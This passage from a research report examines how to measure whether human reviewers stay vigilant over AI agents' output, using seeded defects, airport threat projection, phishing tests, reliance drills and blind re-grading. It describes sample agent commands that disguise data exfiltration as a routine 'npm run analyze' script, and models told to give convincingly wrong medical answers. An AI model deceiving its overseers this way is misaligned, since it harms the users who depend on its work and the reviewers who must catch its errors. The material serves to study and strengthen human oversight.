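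Agarwal and colleagues also found that some of their results reversed depending on who counted as a reviewer. The developer who gives an agent a task often reviews the result, and in 40 percent of agent-written pull requests nobody else does. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if analysts count that developer as an independent reviewer, and less if they don't. The distinction could matter for the GitHub study too. A developer who both assigns and reviews the work can learn to write clearer instructions, and would then approve more of it for that reason.

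*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises a separate doubt about whether the drop in comments is specific to agents. It examined merged pull requests in over 2,000 open-source projects connected with AI and found that human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen for every type of pull request, including those with no sign of AI involvement. Some of those may have involved AI that left no trace. The analysis also didn't follow individual reviewers, so a change in who was reviewing could explain part of the drop. Still, if people are commenting less on everything, repeated exposure to agents' pull requests can't be the only cause.

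None of these studies measured how many defects the agents' work contained or how many the reviewers missed. Yu, Liu and Zhang write that defect rates after merging would be the cleanest test of whether the agents had improved, but the AIDev dataset doesn't include them.

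## Planting known defects to measure vigilance

An organisation can find out how many defects its reviewers miss by planting known errors, called seeded defects, among the real items. If it plants 100 in a quarter and reviewers catch 80, the catch rate for those defects is 80 percent. Repeating the exercise every quarter with defects that are equally hard to spot shows whether the catch rate is falling.

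### What the seeds measure

The share of planted defects that a reviewer catches doesn't depend on the agent's own defect rate, because the organisation knows how many it planted. For example, the maintainer's approval rate rose from 69 to 83 percent between January and July, either because the agent had improved or because the maintainer had become laxer. If the organisation had planted 100 defects in each month, a maintainer who reviewed as before would have caught about 80 both times, while a laxer one would have gone from about 80 to about 45.

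The organisation can correct the defect rate that reviewers observe by dividing it by their catch rate. In July, the maintainer of the improved agent finds defects in 8 percent of its pull requests and catches 80 percent of planted defects, so the corrected rate is 10 percent. The laxer maintainer finds defects in 13.5 percent and catches 45 percent of planted defects, so the corrected rate is 30 percent. Someone has to confirm that the rejected changes were defective, but this method doesn't require searching the approved ones.

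This works only if the seeds are as easy to catch as the agent's real defects. Suppose 30 percent of the pull requests have a real defect, and the laxer maintainer catches 45 percent of the seeds but only 30 percent of the real defects. They then find real defects in 9 percent of the pull requests, and dividing that by the 45 percent catch rate gives an estimated defect rate of 20 percent instead of 30.

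A falling catch rate doesn't prove complacency, since in Lijo's search model the optimal catch rate drops from 92 to 58 percent when the defect rate drops from 10 to 2 percent. If a reviewer's catch rate on planted defects falls by that much, the share of real items with a confirmed defect helps explain why. If that share has fallen from 9.2 to about 1.2 percent, the agent's defect rate is now 2 percent and the reviewer has adjusted correctly. If it has fallen only to 5.8 percent, the defect rate is still 10 percent and the reviewer is checking too little.

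Seeded defects also don't show how often a reviewer rejects sound work. Someone who rejects half of everything at random will catch half the seeds. To measure the false-rejection rate, an organisation can plant sound items too, such as old changes that have run without trouble for a year. It can then use the catch rate and the false-rejection rate to calculate the reviewer's sensitivity and threshold.

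### Making the seeds equally hard

Catch rates depend heavily on the kind of defect. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players missed 11.7 percent of the blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the machine, and 52.5 percent of the attacks hidden behind a familiar script name. A test that used the first kind in January and the second in July would show the catch rate falling from about 88 to 48 percent, even if the reviewers were just as vigilant.

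An organisation can keep differences in difficulty from distorting its results over time by splitting its planted defects into two sets, A and B, and its reviewers into two similar groups. One group gets set A in January and set B in July, and the other gets them in the opposite order. Both months then include both sets, so any difference in difficulty cancels out, and nobody sees the same defect twice. Suppose reviewers would catch 70 percent of set A and 50 percent of set B in January, and everyone's catch rate drops by 10 points by July. With this design, the average catch rate falls from 60 to 50 percent. If everyone had received set A in January and set B in July, it would have seemed to fall from 70 to 40 percent.

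The agent's real defects will change too. After an update, it may stop making the mistakes that the seeds imitate, and a reviewer may sensibly stop looking for them. Reusing the same seeds keeps results comparable between periods, but the seeds gradually become less relevant. An organisation with enough seeds could keep one set fixed and update another.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

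Anthropic's experiment applied this method to permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

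The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, with a margin of error of about two points. Anthropic reports that the testers stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Early in a session, when testers had seen few prompts, they caught only 17 percent of dangerous commands. That rate later fell to 5 percent, and habituation during the session could explain at most this further drop.

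Even that drop is hard to interpret. Each tester saw only one seed, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic says the swap came "partway through" each session, but not whether the vendor chose the position at random. Suppose the dangerous command always appeared after half an hour. Testers who had answered 50 prompts by then would be the fastest clickers, and they might have caught only 5 percent at any point in the session, while the slower testers might have caught 17 percent throughout. The results would look like a decline even though nobody's vigilance had changed.

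Randomising the seed's position would only partly help, because only testers with long sessions can receive a seed after 50 prompts. A fair comparison would include only people whose sessions ran past 50 prompts and randomly assign each of them an early or late seed.

The late figure is also so low that it may not reflect any detection. A tester who rejected 5 percent of all prompts for unrelated reasons would also stop 5 percent of the dangerous ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected ordinary prompts. If they rejected about 3 percent of them, as Claude Code's users do, then by the end they could hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

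The testers weren't working on their own projects either. A developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read a prompt than someone in a disposable environment, so 13.6 percent may be too low for real work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Anthropic calls the participants professional testers in one place and paid developers in another, and doesn't say how much experience they had with coding agents.

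The experiment is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands very readily under these conditions, but it has little bearing on what happens over months. A decline within a session may be an ordinary vigilance decrement, and the same tester might have caught 17 percent again the next morning. To measure change over months, Anthropic would have to retest the same people after they had used the agent for that long.

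Players of Wauters's game caught about two thirds of the threats, nearly five times the testers' rate. They knew the game was testing whether they could catch threats, and about 34 percent of the commands they saw were threats. The two groups also saw different commands, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from knowing about the test or from the higher threat rate. Wauters also found that players' miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a run, but time was running out and players may have hurried.

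### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have far more experience with seeded defects. Schwaninger and Wales write in *One year later* that the idea is older than airport screening, citing psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect something, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, they examine the bag again without the added image.

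In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these projections, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The machines added a threat to 2.9 percent of bags. The screeners knew the system was monitoring their performance.

About 100 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70 percent of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences between them, and the rest is noise. A screener has to examine about 3,450 bags to see 100 projections. Buser and colleagues note that a score with consequences for the individual should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9. To raise reliability from r₁ to r₂, the number of seeds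 has to grow by a factor of

k = r₂(1 − r₁) / [r₁(1 − r₂)]

A reliability of 0.8 requires about 170 projections, and 0.9 requires about 390. Five seeds would therefore give an employer far too little evidence to discipline a maintainer for missing two.

Reliability here means how well the scores distinguish screeners from each other. Detecting a change in one screener is harder. If a screener catches 80 out of 100 seeds, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so a real fall from 80 to 75 percent would probably go unnoticed.

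The study also found that screeners' scores on projected threats predicted how well they found real objects. The airport regularly sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items, and Buser and colleagues had results from nearly 1,200 of these tests on 474 screeners. An earlier study they cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another, so the link may be modest. Still, this seems to be better evidence than anyone has for seeded defects in agents' work.

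Projection data can also show a decline in vigilance. CASRA (2018), a newsletter from a Zurich research centre for security screening, describes a study in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. It fell by 2 percent at first, then faster as the shift went on. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports a four-month field study in which screeners worked for up to an hour at a time. Their hit rate fell with time only when they examined many images per minute. Together with a laboratory experiment, the field study suggested that the screeners' threshold had shifted while their sensitivity had stayed the same.

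These declines happen within a shift, like the one in Anthropic's experiment. Airports have the records to look for declines over years, but they would need to know that the images had stayed equally hard. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows how their difficulty can change. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs screening at American airports, used screeners' results to adjust its image library. It might replace an image that screeners nearly always identified with a harder one, and reassess an image that they often missed.

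Replacing easy images makes sense for training, but it changes the test. Suppose a library is half easy images, of which screeners catch 95 percent, and half hard ones, of which they catch 65 percent, for an average of 80 percent. If the agency replaces half the easy images with hard ones, the average drops to 72.5 percent even though the screeners haven't changed.

Data can also go missing for reasons unrelated to vigilance. In 2013, nearly 14 percent of airports reported no projection results, and TSA attributed this to a change of equipment. Some new machines had software problems, so the projection system stayed switched off for long periods, and some older machines couldn't upload results automatically. GAO later recorded that TSA had begun sending monthly lists of airports with missing data.

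### Simulated phishing and reliance drills

Many companies run simulated phishing tests, sending employees fake scam emails and recording who clicks. As with baggage images, a lower click rate means little if this year's email was easier to recognise than last year's. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to account for this. It rates an email as harder to recognise if it contains few visible signs of fraud, such as a misspelt address, and if its story closely fits the recipient's work.

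The same two ratings would suit seeds for AI agents. Players of Wauters's game most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which 64.7 percent approved. The log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside address, so the sign of danger was visible. But developers run scripts with names like this all the time, and the agent had said it was running a routine analysis.

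Phishing simulations also show that telling people about their mistakes doesn't necessarily make them more vigilant. In a 2022 study by Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun, more than 14,000 employees of one company received simulated phishing emails over fifteen months. Training that appeared when someone fell for an email did not make employees more resistant, and may have made them more likely to fall for later ones.

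*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar tests for people who work with AI. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI system's output worse and records whether the user notices. Someone can edit the output by hand or instruct the model to make a mistake. In one example, a model instructed to answer a medical question wrongly and as convincingly as possible names the wrong heart condition.

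Before planting a mistake, the organisation has to decide what kind to use and whether it can stop the drill before anyone is harmed. Afterwards it checks for side effects and helps users who missed the mistake, first with a warning, then with training if they keep missing planted mistakes. For doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting an error in perhaps one email in a thousand, with the system blocking the doctor from sending that email.

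Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. Missing a planted error doesn't quite show over-reliance in this sense. A doctor who misses one might still write worse emails than the AI on average, or might save so much time that an occasional minor error is worth it. Hunter and colleagues recognise that speed can justify some inaccuracy, and leave it to the organisation to judge how much.

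A single drill is also weak evidence about a reviewer, because someone who catches 80 percent of errors will fail one drill in five, and someone who catches only 20 percent will pass one in five. The proposal has not yet had a proper trial in the workplace. Hunter and colleagues outline a possible experiment with about 150 medical students, who would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. It would test whether the drills reduce over-reliance without making people reject good advice.

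### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether its reviewers' catch rate has fallen from p₁ to p₂. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall, with a 5 percent risk of reporting a change when there is none. The number of seeds needed in each period is then

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. For a fall from 60 to 50 percent, n is about 390. If one item in a hundred is a seed, reviewers have to get through 39,000 items in each period.

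| Catch rate falls from 60% to | Seeds per period | Items per period, at one seed per hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,530 | 153,000 |
| 50% | 390 | 39,000 |
| 40% | 97 | 9,700 |
| 30% | 42 | 4,200 |

Detecting a fall in vigilance half as large takes roughly four times as many planted defects, so the method is good at detecting a collapse but poor at detecting a gentle decline.

For permission prompts, 39,000 items is manageable. Fifty developers who each answer a hundred prompts a day would reach that total in eight working days, although one developer would need 390. The total is much harder to reach in code review. A maintainer who reviews three pull requests a week would take 250 years, and a hundred such maintainers would take two and a half years. If one pull request in ten were a seed, the hundred maintainers could finish in thirteen weeks, but a tenth of their reviews would be of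 fake pull requests.

The formula treats each seed as an independent test, but some people's vigilance drops more than others', so 390 seeds spread over two hundred reviewers give a better estimate for reviewers in general than 390 seeds shown to four. Anthropic's catch rates require fewer seeds, about 105 in each group to detect a difference between 17 and 5 percent. Anthropic had 1,053 seeds in total but doesn't report how many came after 50 or more prompts.

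### Seeds that look fake

Reviewers may catch a seed because something about it looks wrong, without noticing the defect itself. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate a sample of 600 projected threats. The screeners judged 34 percent of such images unrealistic. Sometimes a bomb seemed to pass through another object, or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would try to hide it. They judged 65 percent of the images unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent when it was inside a bag.

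Screeners at that airport caught 88 percent of projected threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real ones the screeners would catch. They also worry that screeners might start looking for signs of a fake image rather than for weapons.

Seeds that look fake can also hide a decline in vigilance. Suppose reviewers always catch the third of seeds that are obviously fake. If their catch rate for the rest falls from 60 to 40 percent, the overall rate falls only from 73 to 60 percent. In code review, a seed may look fake because a colleague wrote it by hand in a style unlike the agent's, or because it sits in a file unrelated to the task. Seeds can also be too hard to find, since a model instructed to make its error convincing may produce one that is harder to spot than an agent's accidental mistake.

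One solution is to reuse mistakes that the agent made, by showing the original pull request to a reviewer who hasn't seen it. How hard these defects are to spot depends on how the organisation found them, since defects that a reviewer caught are easier than average and defects that nobody noticed for months are harder. A thorough audit of a random sample of pull requests would give a more representative set.

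### Seeds that restore vigilance

Planting defects makes them less rare, which weakens the low-prevalence effect and can increase the vigilance an organisation is trying to measure. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, participants searched for two rare letters among similar shapes. The researchers added displays that always contained a target letter, which raised the share of displays with a target from 20 to 40 percent. Four fifths of the added displays contained the same letter.

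Participants' catch rate for real instances of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. For the other letter it rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which was not statistically significant. The frequently planted letter became easier to find even among participants who got no feedback and couldn't distinguish the planted displays from the real ones, so keeping secret which displays are planted doesn't prevent this.

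In another of the experiments, eye tracking showed that participants looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in the planted displays. If an organisation plants only security flaws, its reviewers may get better at finding security flaws but nothing else. Their detection rate for planted flaws would then overstate how well they catch other defects.

The search model shows how large the effect could be for a perfectly calibrated reviewer. If one item in a hundred is a seed and the reviewer treats seeds as real defects, an agent with a 2 percent defect rate appears to have a rate of about 3 percent. The reviewer should then spend 6.3 minutes on each item instead of 4.3, and would catch 72 percent of the defects instead of 58 percent. If the agent's defect rate is 0.5 percent, the reviewer shouldn't check at all without seeds. With seeds, they should spend nearly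 three minutes on every item and would catch more than 40 percent of the defects, so the organisation would be measuring vigilance that exists only because of the test.

If planting defects makes reviewers more vigilant, that may be welcome to an organisation that mainly wants fewer defects to escape. Airports project fake threats onto X-ray images of bags partly for this reason. When the aim is to compare vigilance between two periods, it helps to start planting well before the first and to keep the planting rate constant, so that the planted defects affect both. The benchmark, which is the best catch rate at a given defect rate, also has to include the planted defects. If an agent's defect rate falls from 10 to 2 percent and one item in a hundred has a planted defect, the best catch rate falls from 92 to 72 percent. Leaving out the planted defects would wrongly put the second figure at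 58 percent.

### Reviewers who find out

TSA also tests its screeners by having people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. Local staff had been running these tests, and in 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. According to GAO, screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, which suggests the earlier pass rates were too high. TSA suspected the local tests hadn't stayed secret. Airports had trouble finding people the screeners wouldn't recognise, and used new employees, local officials and staff from other federal agencies.

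Information about the planted defects could do more harm if it leaks gradually than if reviewers had it from the start. If it spreads through a team during the year, reviewers may catch more planted defects while missing more of the agent's real ones, and the organisation would conclude that vigilance had improved when it had declined. Immediate feedback makes this more likely because reviewers learn what the tests look like each time they are told an item was one. Giving feedback only after a measurement period ends would reduce the problem.

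### Harm and consent

Planted defects must not reach production. This is easy with permission prompts, where the system can display a dangerous command without running it, as in Anthropic's experiment. A pull request is riskier because someone may merge it, copy code from it or build on it before the test ends. An organisation should keep a private list of every planted defect and have software that refuses to merge those changes even after a reviewer approves them. In a public project, even an unmerged change could show attackers a working flaw.

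Some settings are too dangerous for live tests. Hunter and colleagues give nuclear command and control as an example, and would run drills there only in a separate training environment. For hospitals, they suggest that a manager could schedule drills away from emergencies, or that doctors could suspend them. Both precautions make a test less realistic, and with the second, doctors know that a test may be coming.

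Reviewers may also object to being deceived. In 2021, maintainers of the Linux kernel banned contributions from the University of Minnesota in a dispute over research by its staff. The researchers had sent the maintainers deliberately flawed changes, without their consent, to see whether review would catch the flaws. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make employees anxious, lead them to distrust good advice, or push them towards AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend a debriefing after each drill.

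An employer can tell reviewers beforehand that seeds will appear from time to time, and who will see the results, without saying when. Knowing this may make the reviewers more careful, but they will have known about the seeds in both periods. Reporting only a team's combined catch rate would make the tests less threatening, and most individual scores would be too imprecise to use anyway.

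## Comparisons in which the quality of the work is known

Seeded defects measure how well reviewers catch errors that someone planted. To measure how well they review the agent's own work, an organisation needs to know how good that work was, or to keep its quality constant while something else changes.

### Grading past work again

The most direct method is to have experts grade a random sample of past items without knowing what the original reviewer decided. The sample has to include both approved and rejected items. Approved items are enough to estimate the escaped-defect rate, but the catch rate also depends on how many defects the reviewer stopped.

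Suppose a maintainer reviewed 1,000 pull requests and approved 830. The graders find defects in 5 percent of the approvals they sample and 45 percent of the rejections. Scaled up, that makes 41.5 defective items among the 830 approvals and 76.5 among the 170 rejections, or 118 in total. The other 93.5 rejections were sound. The three unknown rates are then

q = 118/1,000 = 11.8%

h = 76.5/118 = 65%

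f = 93.5/882 = 10.6%

The catch rate is the least certain of the three. If the experts grade 200 approvals and 100 rejections, they will find only about ten defective approvals, and the margin of error on the catch rate is about 15 percentage points. Two samples of this size, one from January and one from July, would reveal a very large drop in the catch rate but could easily miss a drop from 65 to 50 percent.

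### When the graders are wrong

Experts often disagree about whether a piece of code is acceptable. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes a test in which four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones without knowing which were which. The projects had already merged all 47 human-written changes, but the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them.

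The maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, and some may have been stricter than whoever originally merged the code. Many of the disagreements were probably about details, since the maintainers rated about 85 percent of the merged changes as at least 80 percent of the way to being acceptable. Graders should therefore answer a narrower question than whether they would merge a change, such as whether it fails to do its job or breaks something else.

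Even fairly accurate graders can make a reviewer seem much worse than the reviewer is. If graders are right nine times out of ten on both sound and defective items, they would flag 14 percent of the approvals in the example above, although only 5 percent are defective. This happens because most approvals are sound and the graders wrongly flag a tenth of those. They would estimate the maintainer's catch rate at 40 percent, when it is 65 percent.

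This error doesn't cancel out over time. If the agent's defect rate falls to 4 percent and the maintainer reviews exactly as before, the same graders will put the catch rate at 25 percent. To the organisation, vigilance would appear to have fallen from 40 to 25 percent, when only the agent had changed. A second expert who independently checked every item the first one flagged would remove most of these false alarms.

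### Why old and new work belong in one batch

Graders' standards can drift, as reviewers' do. METR warns that open-source projects may change what they expect of code as agents write and review more of it. Suppose an agent's defect rate stays at 12 percent, but a grader overlooks 10 percent of the defects in January and 40 percent in July. The grader will report defect rates of 10.8 and 7.2 percent, and the organisation will conclude that the agent's defect rate has fallen by a third.

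To prevent this, the organisation can keep January's items until July and have the graders assess them together with July's in one shuffled batch. The graders may still overlook some defects, but they will apply the same standard to both months.

The graders also shouldn't be able to tell which month an item came from. They need to see each change against the code as it stood at the time, so METR uploaded its changes to private copies of the projects restored to that state. Graders who remember a bug that surfaced in the spring will find more fault with January's work than with July's, because July's bugs have had less time to surface.

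A mixed batch doesn't help if graders and reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose the 830 approvals also contain 40 subtle defects that neither the maintainer nor the graders notice. The true defect rate is then 15.8 percent and the true catch rate 48 percent, but the graders still report a defect rate of 12 percent and a catch rate of 65 percent. If such defects become more common during the year, the graders won't notice that the quality of the work has declined.

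Graders and reviewers who rely on the same evidence are likely to miss the same errors. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. A grader who trusts passing tests would therefore agree with a reviewer who wrongly approved a change for the same reason. Graders from another team, with more time and different tools, are a better choice.

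### Keeping an old version of the agent in service

An organisation can also hold quality fixed by giving a random tenth of its tasks to the same old version of the agent all year, and the rest to whichever version is current. The old version doesn't improve, so if reviewers approve more of its work in July than in January, either the reviewers or the tasks have changed. A difference in approval between the two versions in the same month reflects their quality, because the same people review both.

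Take the earlier case in which the agent's defect rate fell from 30 to 20 percent while the maintainer became somewhat laxer. A frozen version would have produced these approval rates:

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | 69% | 74.9% |
| Current version | 69% | 80.6% |

The two versions are identical in January. The rise along the top row comes from the change in reviewing, and the gap in the July column comes from the better agent.

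A rise in the top row doesn't prove that reviewers have habituated, because they may extend their trust in the new version to the frozen one. Suppose the new version has a defect rate of 10 percent, the frozen one still has 30 percent, and nothing on a pull request shows which version wrote it. The overall defect rate is 12 percent, and a rational maintainer would raise their threshold accordingly. With the sensitivity and costs used earlier, they would then approve 79 percent of the frozen version's work, up from 69 percent, without becoming less attentive.

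Labelling each pull request with its version would let reviewers treat the two versions differently. Their opinion of one may still affect their opinion of the other, since participants in the belief-updating experiment carried about three tenths of their opinion of an AI from one task to the next. A safer design gives some reviewers only the frozen version, so they never see the better version's work. Their approval rate could still rise for good reasons, but re-grading a sample of their decisions would show whether their catch rate is appropriate for the frozen version's actual defect rate.

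The organisation has to assign tasks at random, or people will give the frozen version only the jobs that seem too easy to get wrong. If tasks also get harder over the year, the frozen version would make more mistakes in July, which would lower its approval rate and could hide people becoming less careful. Comparing the versions within July would still be fair.

Reliably detecting a rise from 69 to 74.9 percent takes about 900 pull requests from the frozen version in each period. These are easy to collect in January, when every pull request comes from that version, but in July only a tenth do, so reviewers would have to review about 9,000 to see 900. Using the frozen version in July also adds defects. In the example, 10.5 percent of its pull requests that month have a defect that escapes review, compared with 7 percent for the current version, so using it for a tenth of the tasks adds about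 one escaped defect for every 300 pull requests.

METR's study contains a comparison much like the one in the July column. The maintainers reviewed work by five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, in mixed batches. The share that passed both the tests and the maintainers' review rose sharply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but barely changed from there to Claude 4 Opus. Growing trust can't explain this pattern, since the maintainers didn't know which model had written what.

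The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the models' scores on the automated tests. METR considers this only weak evidence because the result depends on which models are included. If the difference is real, a reviewer who based their trust on a vendor's benchmark scores would relax their scrutiny too quickly.

### The same work under different labels

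Quality is also fixed when two groups judge the same item and researchers change only what each group is told about who made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI grading system. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the fair mark 8 and the proposed mark too harsh, while the others saw only one, which made the fair mark 2 and the proposed mark too generous.

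The teachers then gave their own mark. When the proposed mark was too harsh, their marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought the proposed mark came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which gives their headline figure of 22 percent. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14 percent.

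When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference, but that estimate is much less precise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

Teachers left roughly half of the three-point error uncorrected under either label, even though they could see which answers were right. The AI label therefore accounts for only a small part of the failure to correct harsh marks. Because the result is an average distance, we can't tell whether more teachers left the AI's mark alone or they made smaller corrections.

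The effect looked larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School's article about the study, *AI blind spot*, presents these groups as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The paper makes a weaker claim because the confidence intervals for some of the groups overlap. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

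Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to perceived competence, because teachers who thought more highly of the grader's ability corrected harsh marks less. But the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own mark, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague. A lower opinion of the AI seems unlikely to make people defer to it more.

Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. About half of the respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* said they scrutinized complicated logic more strictly in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, respondents who were less willing to accept a change if AI had written it outnumbered those who were more willing. This held for all eight kinds of change, even when both versions had passed the automated tests. However, the question about AI always came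 second and was worded differently, which probably exaggerated the gap.

Randomised labels avoid that problem. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) collected 1,788 reviews from 447 engineers at Microsoft and found that the code author's seniority biased the reviews, but disclosing that the author had used AI did not. The engineers rated the code's quality and its author's competence. They might still miss more defects under one label without rating the code differently.

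### Repeating a label test

A single label test shows how people treat AI work at one moment. If an organisation repeated it with the same reviewers, it could see how their treatment of the agent changes as they gain experience. It would need two equally difficult sets of pull requests, one for January and one for July, and would randomly label each item as written by a person or by the agent. The reviewers might catch these shares of the defective items:

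| Label | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 80% | 75% |
| Written by the agent | 80% | 50% |

The catch rate for work labeled as human fell by 5 points, perhaps because everyone was busier in July. The catch rate for work labeled as the agent's fell by 30 points. The label accounts for the extra 25 points, since the work under the two labels was equally good. Ordinary human-written pull requests are a weaker control because their quality may change too.

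Part of the 25 points may be warranted. If the agent's real defect rate fell from 30 to 10 percent over the same months, the best catch rate for its work, at the costs used earlier, would fall from 80 to 59 percent. The reviewers would then be catching 9 points too few of the defects labelled as the agent's. If the agent hadn't improved, they would be catching 30 points too few, and none of the extra leniency would be justified.

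The test doesn't distinguish a reviewer who trusts the agent too much from one who approves anything with its name on it by reflex. Like a test with seeded defects, it needs sound items to measure false rejections. Reviewers also have to believe the labels, which may be difficult if they have learned to recognise the agent's style.

### Changes in quality that nobody announced

Sometimes a fault makes a system worse and the people overseeing it don't know. If someone later works out how much worse, the change in approval shows how well the overseers could tell good work from bad. Since the approval rate equals 1 − f − q(h − f), it follows that

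h − f = fall in approval / rise in defect rate

Suppose a faulty update raises an agent's defect rate from 10 to 30 percent overnight, and a reviewer's approval rate drops from 83 to 69 percent. The gap between the reviewer's catch rate, h, and false-rejection rate, f, is then 14/20, or 70 percentage points. Substituting that into the formula for the approval rate gives an f of 10 percent and an h of 80 percent. If a laxer reviewer caught 45 percent of defects and rejected 5 percent of sound work, the approval rate would drop only from 91 to 83 percent.

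The calculation requires the defect rate before and after the change. It also assumes that reviewers keep the same habits, so it works best for the days just before and after the fault begins, when reviewers have had little time to react. The new defects must also be about as hard to spot as the old ones.

A real fault of this kind affected a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave its call workers a tool that scores the risk in reports of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, or send it for investigation. They also hear the caller's account and can look up the family's records. They need a supervisor's approval to dismiss the reports that the tool flags as highest risk.

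De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what happened when the tool wrongly read some entries in these records as zero and, as a result, often showed a score that was too low. According to Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, the workers didn't know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019. The researchers had the scores the workers saw and the corrected scores for the same reports.

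The workers paid attention to the tool but didn't follow it blindly. Once they had it, they screened in 71 percent of the reports whose corrected score was high enough for a flag, up from 58 percent before. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those with understated scores and only around 30 percent of the rest. Investigators opened a case in more than half of the reports with understated scores that they followed up, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the additional investigations seem justified.

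The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Workers screened in 66 percent of all flagged reports and 57 percent of those that the tool had flagged by mistake. A later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found hints that mistaken flags had led workers to order unnecessary investigations, but it had only 41 such flags to analyse, too few to be sure.

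### Whether the call workers noticed the errors

The fault erased signs of past trouble, so it understated the risk mainly for families who had such signs in their records. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from other data which scores would be wrong. A worker who read the records and ignored the score would therefore have screened in more of the families whose risk was understated, without noticing any error.

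*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. A worker who ignores a score of 13 that should have been 17 isn't misled by it, but hasn't caught the mistake either. The study is good evidence that the workers used their own judgement, but it doesn't show how often they caught mistakes.

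A separate source of information probably helped the call workers a great deal. Digital Health Insights describes experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, in which an AI system wrongly predicted how well fictitious patients would respond to a treatment. Doctors saw how the patients fared but didn't notice the error. In the second experiment, they didn't notice that the treatment had no effect at all. The call workers could compare each score with records that the fault hadn't affected, while the doctors had to spot a pattern across many patients. A maintainer who reads the code is in a similar position to the call workers, but one who reads only the agent's summary is closer to the doctors.

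The direction of an error can also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of mistakes in the sentences recommended to judges in Maryland. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too low but discount those that were too high. The Greek teachers deferred more to an AI when it was too harsh. A reviewer's response to one kind of error may therefore be a poor guide to their response to another.

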